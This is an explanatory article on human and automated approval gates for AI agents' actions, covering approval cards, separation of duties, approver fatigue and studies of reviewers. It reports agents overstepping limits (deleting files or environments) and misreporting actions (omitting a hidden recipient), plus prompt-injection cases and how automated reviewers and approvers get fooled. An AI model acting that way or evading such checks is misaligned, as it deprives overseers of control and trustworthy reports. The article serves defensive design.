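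AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because the proposed action alone doesn't give them enough to judge. This can help them spot misunderstandings, but Grigorev's agent gave a plausible reason for a disastrous command, so the card should show the calculated effect first. If nobody responds in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the action if they don't respond either.

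### Separation of duties and m-of-n approval

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. This rule is easy to break by accident with an agent. An engineer tells an agent what to change, the agent submits the change under its own account, and the engineer approves it. The record shows two accounts, but only one person has looked at the change. The gate should treat whoever gave the agent its task as an author of the change. When the code-hosting service GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, it barred the developer who asked for a change from approving it.

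GitHub's protected environments apply a similar check to deployment, the step that puts a change into use. A deployment job pauses until a listed reviewer approves it, and the job can't read the environment's credentials before then. An agent that edited the job to avoid the approval therefore wouldn't get the credentials. A company can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one needs to approve. It can also bar the person who started the deployment from approving it. Because reviewers approve a job rather than a calculated plan, the job must apply a plan saved before the approval.

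Changes that call for more than one approver can use m-of-n approval, in which any m people from a group of n must agree. With two of five, one stolen key is not enough to approve a change, and the group can still approve changes while three people are away. A single refusal should stop the request until someone has dealt with the objection, because ignoring refusals can make a wrong approval more likely. Suppose each person would wrongly approve one bad change in five, independently of the others. If the gate assigns two people and both must agree, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If it asks all five and accepts the first two approvals, even if the others refuse, the chance is 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single approver.

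AWS introduced multi-party approval in June 2025. A company names a team of approvers and the number who must agree. The feature works only for operations that AWS has connected to it. The first was access to a specially protected backup store when the company has lost control of the account that owns the store. A company that wants two people to approve an agent's firewall changes needs another tool, such as a GitHub rule that requires two reviews before a change is accepted.

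An incident at Amazon shows why access controls and review have to work together. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a disruption in December 2025 by deciding to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon disputes this. Its spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their cloud costs. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, a control that fits both accounts.

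### Emergency overrides

The second approver may be asleep when an outage happens at night, so companies keep an emergency override, often called "break glass", that lets one person act without the usual approval. Without one, engineers tend to keep private copies of powerful credentials, and an agent on the same computer may find them, as the agent at PocketOS found a token.

An emergency override should remove only the wait for a second person. The engineer still signs the exact change, and the executor still records it before applying it. The emergency access should expire within an hour or so, and every use should alert people outside the team and lead to a review the next day. An agent may prepare the repair, but it must not be able to declare an emergency, since it could then skip approval whenever a task seemed urgent. On GitHub, administrators can bypass an environment's protection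 rules unless the company turns this off, so an agent must never run with an administrator's credentials.

Companies can make it easier to stop something than to restart it. For example, they could let one engineer immediately block an outside address or pause an agent's payments, but require the normal approval to remove the block or restart the payments. A block can itself cause an outage, so it should expire unless a second person confirms it.

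### Do outside approvals prevent failures?

Many large companies send changes for approval to a manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews other teams' work. Research by DORA, a programme that studies how organisations develop and run software, suggests that this does little for reliability. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports the early results, drawn from more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes less often, took longer to deliver them and recovered more slowly from failures, yet their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no measurable relationship with performance.

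DORA's 2019 report similarly found that respondents whose organisations had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It again found no evidence that such processes were associated with fewer failed changes.

These are correlations between people's answers about their own organisations, and a company may have set up a board because its systems kept failing. The surveys also measured how often changes fail, so they could easily miss the benefit of a board that prevents one disaster in ten years. They predate coding agents, which can submit far more changes than a human team.

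The results are stronger evidence against review by people far from the work than against review in general. A colleague who maintains the supplier database probably knows whether it has a public address, but a board member who sees forty changes in an afternoon is unlikely to know.

Auditors reply that approval has purposes besides preventing outages. They want to know whether one employee could change the accounting system to hide a theft, which a low failure rate doesn't show. American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors commonly test who can change the systems involved. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires documented approval by authorised people for changes to live systems.

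The auditors are right to want separation of duties, but it doesn't require approval by a distant board. Forsgren and her co-authors argue that peer review is enough if the deployment system records who reviewed each change and blocks unreviewed changes. Peer review also suits changes by agents, provided the reviewer is a second person who knows the system.

### Changes to the gate itself

The other approvals depend on a few settings in the approval gate itself. A wrong entry there can authorise every later action, whereas a wrong firewall rule exposes one system.

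| Setting | Effect of one wrong change |
|---|---|
| List of approvers and their keys | The wrong person's signatures pass every check |
| Approval threshold | Larger payments go through without a card |
| Risk rules | Dangerous changes count as routine |
| Supplier's payout account | Properly approved payments go to the wrong place |
| Keys that sign the log | Somebody can produce false records that verify |

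Changes to the approval settings need the strictest rule in the company. The existing settings must govern any change to them, so lowering the number of approvers from three to two takes three approvals. In AWS's multi-party approval, for example, the current team has to approve changes to its own membership or threshold. No standing permission or emergency override should cover these settings, and each change should have its own approval card, so that reviewers don't overlook the addition of an approver in a batch of forty routine edits.

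A delay after approval adds protection when several approvers have made the same mistake. The gate could notify all approvers through a channel the agent can't reach, wait 24 hours, and let any one of them cancel the change. But suspending a stolen key should take effect immediately, at one person's request. The suspension must not reduce the number of approvals required, or an attacker could suspend honest approvers until a single accomplice could approve a change.

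The rule also has to cover everything that can change these settings indirectly, including the cloud account where the gate runs, the code repository that holds its rules, and its administrators' accounts. An agent that manages the company's servers should have no access to the server that runs the gate.

Small companies may have only two people who can approve such changes, and a payout account may change several times a month. For payout accounts, a second person's approval and the phone call to the supplier may be all they can manage. Even these two checks would have produced a card last week, before any invoice was due.

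## Do approvers notice when the action is wrong?

A card protects the company only if the person reading it notices when something is wrong. To prove that their gateway runs only what the approver approved, Kodathala and colleagues had to assume that she bases her decision on the trusted fields. Researchers have tested whether people notice a wrong action in simulated online banking and, more recently, when approving agents' requests. Many participants approved the wrong action even when the screen correctly showed its details.

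### Account numbers in a text message

When a bank texts a customer the payee's account number along with a code, it relies on her to compare that number with the one she meant to pay. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested how well 92 people did this. In some transfers, the text message contained a different account number from the one the participant had entered, as it would if malicious software had changed the payment on its way to the bank. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21 per cent of participants didn't notice when half the digits were different. When only one of the eight digits was different, 61 per cent of the altered transfers went through.

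The first figure is more relevant to fraud, because a thief will rarely control an account whose number is one digit away from the supplier's. It is also more worrying, because about one person in five confirmed the payment even though half the account number was wrong. The finance manager's task is harder, since the supplier's account number has 22 characters and she didn't enter it herself.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, tried to improve detection by reading the payment aloud. They simulated two versions of a small USB device that displays the account number and amount the bank has received, one silent and one that also speaks them. Ten master's students entered five payments from a printed sheet with each version, believing they were judging how easy the devices were to use. In each set of five, the simulated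 bank changed one digit of one account number. Seven students missed the change with the silent device, and four missed it with the speaking one. All ten used the silent device first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The researchers then ran a larger trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small fees. They received 2,249 submissions but kept only 413, because most participants had skipped payments, entered them wrongly or refused all five. The number of altered digits varied between groups, but overall 12 per cent of participants noticed the change with the silent device and 33 per cent with the speaking one. Some participants probably accepted everything without looking, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart from people who looked and missed the change, so the trial is a poor measure of how well people can compare numbers when they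 try. That problem matters less for an approval gate, which also has to work when a manager doesn't look.

After both trials, Alhanahnah and Chadwick still doubted that a better display was enough. They preferred the German card readers that make the customer retype the payment details, because the bank stops the payment if there is any mismatch, even a typing mistake. With a confirm button, an inattentive customer lets a wrong payment through.

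Alzomai and colleagues proposed having software make the comparison. The customer photographs the payment on her computer screen, and software on her phone reads the photograph and compares it with the bank's message. Twelve people made 60 attempts, and the software read the details correctly in 49. An approval gate can make a similar comparison without a photograph by looking up the account that the company paid last time.

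### When the phone fills in the code

A customer can notice a wrong account number only if she opens the message that contains it. In 2018 Apple introduced Security Code AutoFill, which finds the code in an incoming text message and offers it above the keyboard, so she can enter it with one tap. This makes logging in more convenient and prevents typing errors. When she approves a payment, the bank still sends the amount and the payee and ties the code to them, but she no longer has to open the message to get the code. *Security code AutoFill*, a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, pointed this out while Apple was still testing the feature. Gutmann and Murdoch's paper *Taken Out of Context* also discusses the problem.

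Apple then changed the feature to show the amount next to the code when the message includes an amount. *When Convenience Creates Risk* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) says this removed one symptom but left the cause. The payee was still missing, so a customer who saw the right amount could assume that the whole payment was right. Both posts analyse the design but don't measure how many customers stopped reading their messages.

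The first post also asks whether banks can fairly hold customers liable for not checking the details when their phones encourage them to skip that step. A company should ask the same question before it blames a manager for approving a bad payment from a notification.

A gate that doesn't use codes can have the same flaw. If the phone's lock screen offers an "Approve" button, the manager can confirm the payment before she has opened the card. The gate should accept her decision only from the page that shows the full card. If the gate sends codes by text message, that page should repeat the payment details directly above the field for the code, because the phone may fill in the code before she has read the message.

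### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). No AI agents were involved, but Bybit had several of the protections that a careful company would want when approving AI agents' actions. It kept the money in a wallet disconnected from the internet, required at least three people to sign each transaction, and stored the signing keys on separate hardware devices.

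The signers used a web page from Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they saw a routine transfer to the intended destination. But the page sent their devices a different transaction, which replaced the program that controlled the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* confirms that this transaction carried three valid signatures. The thieves could then empty the wallet.

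The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, traced the false page to a Safe developer's computer. Bybit says that Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, found no sign of a break-in on Bybit's systems. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

At Bybit, the binding between approval and transaction worked, since the transaction that ran was exactly the one that three people had signed. But the approval page showed them false information, and the proof by Kodathala and colleagues assumes that this page is accurate.

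Requiring three signatures didn't help, because all three people relied on the same page. Extra approvers reduce errors only if their mistakes are independent, and a false page that deceives one approver will probably deceive the others.

The signers did have a second display, on their hardware devices, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they didn't check the full details there. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, admitted that he hadn't fully checked his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

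More care might have prevented the theft, but only if the devices showed something that a person could interpret. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that a signer needs to see the exact amount, the destination, the type of operation and any risks. Without these, she is in effect trusting the computer that prepared the transaction. Ledger Insights reports that in the Bybit transaction a single obscure parameter was set to one instead of zero, with disastrous consequences. A signer could have read every character without understanding what that value meant.

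After the theft, Safe advised signers to make sure they fully understand what they sign. Software can help by turning the parameter into a sentence, such as "This is not a transfer. It replaces the program that controls the wallet." The second display has to derive that sentence from the signed data, because text copied from the first page would repeat the deception.

### 960 decisions about agents' requests

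An approver who sees the actual action can also miss the problem when the evidence is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to give the external auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks normal. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction.

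The researchers call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the problem is visible in the request itself. To find out what helps people notice either kind, they had 80 volunteers approve or refuse agents' requests, with 20 volunteers using each of four screens.

- The first screen had only a short description of the action.
- The second added the exact parameters.
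- The third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in the order they happened.
- The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third in a different arrangement. The instruction came first, in the user's own words, followed by the relevant steps and the exact action. Directly above the buttons was a statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Volunteers could open the steps that supported the statement.

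The ledger never labelled a request as a violation, so the volunteers still had to judge for themselves. After two practice rounds, each made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were legitimate and six broke the instruction. There were 960 decisions in total, 240 for each screen.

| Screen | Wrong requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
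|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact parameters | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger with linked consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Wrong approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated the ledger's effect at 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore have had no effect. Hossain and colleagues didn't publish a plan for their analysis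 in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. The third screen added both the original instruction and the log, so the study can't show which helped more.

People with more evidence also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 with the ledger compared with 10 of 120 with the short description. They took longer too. At the median time per decision, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description, 64 with the log and 55 with the ledger. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the evidence for this difference is slightly stronger than for the fall in wrong approvals, since its interval just excludes zero. The volunteers found both the log and the ledger much more demanding than the short description.

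Even with the ledger, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the wrong requests. They approved 7 of 40 local violations, which they could have recognised from the request alone, and 22 of 80 cumulative ones. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

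A company's own staff probably won't have the same rates. The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media communities and had no money at stake. A finance manager knows her suppliers and would have to answer for a loss. But half of the requests in the study were wrong. She may see one bad payment in a thousand, and people who rarely find a problem tend to stop looking.

The volunteers' task was also easier in one respect, because the study assumed that the statements of consequence were correct. A real gate has to produce them with software that records the agent's steps and tracks which files the agent made from which other files. Hossain and colleagues tested software of this kind on 120 situations with a violation. It detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence in six. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless situations.

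The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the complete record and 51 when part of the record was missing. Without the user's restrictions to compare against, it detected 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. Attacked runs that ended in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small language model as the agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. In each case, four fewer legitimate tasks finished. Software can therefore stop many clear violations before they reach a person, leaving that person more time for requests where the monitor lacks evidence.

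### Can a clearer record mislead?

A clear summary may make approvers more confident without making them more accurate. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also increased their false confidence. In their own study, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. But they did not test how volunteers would react to a false statement of consequence. They want the next study to include deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether reviewers catch them.

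They also cite two 2026 studies of people who watch or talk to an agent. Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them, which is another reason not to let the agent write the card. Tang and colleagues studied agents that use a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Human oversight helped people avoid manipulative interfaces, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Someone who has to follow every click may miss a problem elsewhere on the screen, so watching is a poor substitute for a card that collects the relevant facts at the moment of decision.

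### Fifteen language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested approval cards on language models, which some agent products already use as automated approvers. They gave 15 current models from nine companies the same requests both as the agent's own description and as a card that trusted software had composed from the canonical action. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks with the description and 98 per cent with the card.

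In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outsider and leaves this out of its description. All 15 models approved the action when shown the description and refused it when shown the card, which named both recipients. One model's explanation for approving was that the action matched the request exactly, but it refused when shown the card because of the extra recipient.

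With the card, the models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of these refusals, so the rate might be lower with realistic requests.

The experiment shows that the card contained the information needed to detect these attacks and that the agent's description usually didn't. It doesn't measure how often people would detect them, and Kodathala and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model processes all the text on a short card, whereas a person in a hurry may look only at the name and the amount. People may also get used to harmless cards, which a model can do only if its input includes them. In the experiment by AlZomai and colleagues, participants also had the correct account number in front of them, and many overlooked the difference.

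A company could still use a model to stop suspicious requests before they reach the manager. The model's approval shouldn't replace hers, because an attacker who finds wording that deceives the model could keep using it.

### What should the card show?

For the supplier payment, a card based on this evidence could look like this:

```
PAY 48,200.00 EUR to Example Supplies
Account:   XX00 1234 5678 9012 3477 31
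From:      operating-01
Invoice:   INV-2291

The supplier's account has changed since last week, and no earlier payments have gone to the new one. The old account was XX00 5502 1180 0046 9913 08. The purchasing clerk phoned the supplier yesterday, using the number in the original contract, and the supplier read out the account number.

YOUR INSTRUCTION
"Pay approved invoices to suppliers' usual accounts."

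WHAT WILL HAPPEN
The money will go to an account we have never paid.
The bank may be unable to get it back.

            [ Refuse ]      [ Approve ]

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (not verified)
"Routine payment. The supplier has updated its bank details."
```

The approval card shows the recipient and the amount first and in full, because a shortened account number could hide the digits that changed. For an email, the card needs every recipient, including blind copies, and for a transaction like Bybit's it needs the type of operation. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, exact parameters alone were associated with a fall in wrong approvals from 55.0 to 43.3 per cent, and each decision took about seven seconds longer.

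The card has a section on what changed because people are bad at comparing long numbers. The gate compares the numbers and shows the manager the result, along with both numbers so that she can check it. For a configuration change, it would show the old and new values. None of the studies above tested such a warning, so its benefit is an inference from how often people missed altered digits. The warning should appear only when something important has changed, because a warning on every card would soon lose its effect.

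The card has to show the original instruction in the manager's own words, which the gate records when she gives the agent its task. A paraphrase by the agent might leave out "usual", the one word that conflicts with this payment. The monitor's results support including the instruction, because the monitor missed most cumulative violations when it didn't have the user's restrictions. A person who has forgotten what she asked for has the same difficulty. If she gave the instruction months ago, the card should include the date.

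The card should state the consequence directly above the buttons, as in the ledger. Trusted software should write this statement from recorded facts and let the manager open the evidence behind each part. It should mark anything it can't determine as unknown, as in previews of configuration changes. Hossain and colleagues left verdicts out of the ledger to keep their comparison fair, so their study doesn't show whether a card should call an action a violation. But if the software is certain a payment breaks a firm rule, the gate should block it without asking anyone.

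The agent's explanation comes last, in its own labelled area, because the manager should see the facts before an argument for approval. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Bansal, Vasconcelos and others showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system unless they make its conclusions easier to check. An explanation such as "The new account is on page 2 of the amended contract" gives the manager something to check, unlike "Routine payment", although she would still have to confirm that the amendment is genuine.

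For the riskiest payments, the gate can also fail in the safer way that the German card readers do. Before it shows the card for a first payment to a new account, it could ask the manager to type the account number from a document the agent can't edit. If she copies it from the original contract, she will enter the old number, and the gate will stop the payment even if she hasn't noticed anything wrong.

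## How often should an agent have to ask?

It is reasonable to ask the finance manager to type an account number from the original contract for one payment a week, but doing so for every payment would fill much of her day. A company therefore has to decide which actions deserve a person's attention. Requiring approval too rarely lets wrong payments go out without anyone seeing them, while requiring it too often leads the manager to approve the wrong payments she sees out of habit.

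### The cost of forty requests a day

Suppose the invoice agent proposes 40 actions a day and every one needs approval. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, the decisions would take about 11 minutes a day with a short description (16.3 seconds each) and about 22 with the ledger (33.2 seconds each). Over 220 working days, that adds up to roughly one working week with the short description and two with the ledger. Yan (2026) recorded about 8 seconds per request in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. At that speed, the daily total would be about 5 minutes.

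These sums leave out the interruptions. The manager has to stop what she is doing and remember what the agent was working on, and the agent's task waits until she answers. Even so, a company that pays 40 large invoices a day can spare 22 minutes. A bigger problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer looking closely at what they approve.

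### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concern safe commands, and an attentive user might approve just as many, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read plans, but it is weaker evidence that they should refuse more commands, because people also reject plans when they prefer another approach.

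Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may explain the low overall rate better than it explains the decline. Part of the decline may have arisen because the testers who reached 50 requests were hastier from the start. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing such requests with its own automated review, so independent replication would be valuable.

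Many users turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start without checks.

Some users who let agents act without asking come to regret it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, 158 of which describe confirmed harm. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request told the user too little to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People publish disasters more often than uneventful sessions, so the study can't show how risky automatic approval is, but it does show how the two problems make each other worse. One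 user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what the consequences could be and how much time they had. The finance manager may therefore read a card carefully on a quiet Monday and skim the same card at the end of the month. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a gate stopped asking for approval after ten approvals of the same kind, it could give the agent a permission based on cards the manager approved while tired.

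### Thresholds, known accounts and running totals

The simplest way to ask less often is to let small payments through without approval. A threshold of 1,000 euros limits the loss from any single mistake, but an agent can split a large payment, so the policy also needs a limit on the running total.

The total has to cover all the agent's sessions and payees. If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend twice the limit within a few minutes around that time, so a rolling 24-hour limit is better. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues requires a new approval once a user's agents reach five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. This catches a sudden burst, but an agent that stayed just below the limit could still spend almost 29,000 dollars in a day. A company therefore also needs a limit over a longer period.

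Another option is to ask only about first-time payees. This helps against invoice fraud because the thief usually needs the money to go to a new account. The rule must identify payees by account number, or the payment of 48,200 euros would count as routine. It also needs an amount limit, so that one earlier payment of 50 euros to an account doesn't let the agent send it 50,000 without asking.

### Standing permissions and batches

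A standing permission combines these limits in a single approval. The manager could allow up to ten payments a month to one supplier's account, each of up to 1,000 euros, for three months. AWS advises companies to limit each permission to a specific command, resource or set of parameters and to make it easy to revoke. High-risk actions should either be excluded from standing permissions or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS rejects permissions that cover a whole type of action without further limits, because they remove human oversight of every action of that type.

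Such permissions are easy to create by accident. Anthropic found that many users had allowed Claude Code to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. Permission to "pay suppliers" would restrict an invoice agent just as little. The manager should read the card for a standing permission more carefully than the card for a payment, because a careless approval covers every later use. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues adds a safeguard, since spending above the running total triggers a request that no standing permission can satisfy.

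Reviewing changes in batches also reduces interruptions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less attention from the user. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes from the other three were still held for the user to review. YoloFS asks the user right away when an agent tries to read a sensitive file, because a read can't be undone.

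The manager can also approve payments in a batch, as long as they haven't left the account. This means fewer interruptions, but the manager must still check all nine account numbers. Batches can also come too late to be useful. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. By the end, an earlier error may have spoiled everything the agent did after making it.

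### Can rules written in advance replace requests?

Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. Each person in the third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

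| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. After statistical adjustment, they were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that had to approve each action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They were also 14.5 points behind the automated-review group, but that gap was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either.

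The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the seven actions came back to them as requests. They approved 133 of 199 requests, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. Only 15 unwanted actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but their ratings of control didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups.

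Not every approval was a mistake. Even in the first group, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. No real money was at stake, and the assignment wasn't fully random because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Still, the results suggest that writing the rules oneself doesn't ensure protection. They also count against the assumption that fewer requests make people stricter, since people who received 10 requests were no stricter than people who received 18.

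A company can write more decisive rules than a person setting up an assistant in a minute or two, and can enforce them outside the model. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. Software checks every tool call against the list before the call runs. Uchibeke's company tested it with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) succeeded. Under the strictest rules, none of 879 did, and a 5,000-dollar prize went unclaimed.

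The strictest rules gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the result was almost certain. The contest shows that persuading the model achieves nothing when separate software makes the decision. But it is weak evidence about the rules a company would want, which must let legitimate payments through. Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version checks each call separately, so it can miss payments split across several calls, and that its reference software can't yet pass a request to a person.

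### Automated reviewers in use

The leading coding agents now send many approval requests to another model instead of a person. Anthropic introduced this as auto mode in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and Claude then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

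OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, described in *Auto-review*. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must request approval to go beyond it. A separate reviewer agent answers these requests in the person's place. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals, partly because an agent that keeps trying variations may find one that deceives the reviewer.

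In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them and didn't tire. It is therefore better than a bored person at screening routine commands. But it missed one dangerous command in nine, which is too many for large payments. Anthropic itself recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some customers set the same limit. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each call himself when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these examples, and most of the evidence concerns programming. A finance department also has to consider its records, because when an automated reviewer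 approves a payment, there is no signature from a human approver.

### Floods of requests

An attacker can create approval fatigue on purpose. Many login systems send a notification with an "Approve" button to the user's phone, and someone who has stolen the password can trigger one notification after another. In September 2022 an intruder did this to an Uber contractor, who didn't approve the first requests but eventually accepted one.

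Login providers responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into their phone. A user who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so they can no longer let a thief in by tapping "approve" because they're tired. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for notifications from its Authenticator app in May 2023.

Number matching is less useful against a hijacked agent. The finance manager started the agent herself and expects its requests, so a number on the agent's screen doesn't help her tell a good request from a bad one. Typing the account number from the contract would help her do that.

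The gate's limits on open requests, duplicates and refusals also help, but in simulations by Kodathala and colleagues about half the floods still succeeded, because the attacker gets a few chances before the lockout. The limits therefore work best combined with clear cards. If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in four, at least one of three attempts will succeed 58 per cent of the time. If a clearer card reduces her error rate to one in twenty, that falls to 14 per cent.

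Refusals have to count across similar requests, because a request that differs by one cent is no longer a duplicate. Opening a new session must not reset the count. After a lockout, a person has to find out why the agent kept asking before anyone lets it continue.

### Approve everything, or set firm limits?

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the approver more likely to approve the next one. When every action needed approval, 35 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 62 per cent when none did. Requiring approval only for amounts and new payees gave the lowest figure, 31 per cent. The researchers assumed how quickly the approver tired, and the policies ranked differently at other rates, so the simulation can't show which policy is best.

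Of the 31 per cent, 25 percentage points came from actions that the policy allowed without asking, and about 6 came from wrong approvals. Asking less often moved most of the risk from tired approvers' mistakes to gaps in the policy.

This supports the case for having a person approve every consequential action. Nobody can write a rule for every kind of mistake, but a person may notice that an invoice describes work the company never ordered. A rule this simple is also easy to audit and doesn't depend on somebody classifying each action correctly. For a company with five payments a day, asking about all of them takes little time and leaves no payment unreviewed.

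Those who prefer few approvals reply that a person's attention is limited. The fiftieth request of the day gets less of it, and people who receive too many requests switch them off. A firm limit works equally well however busy the approver is. It can also prevent losses from actions the approver would have approved, if it covers the right actions.

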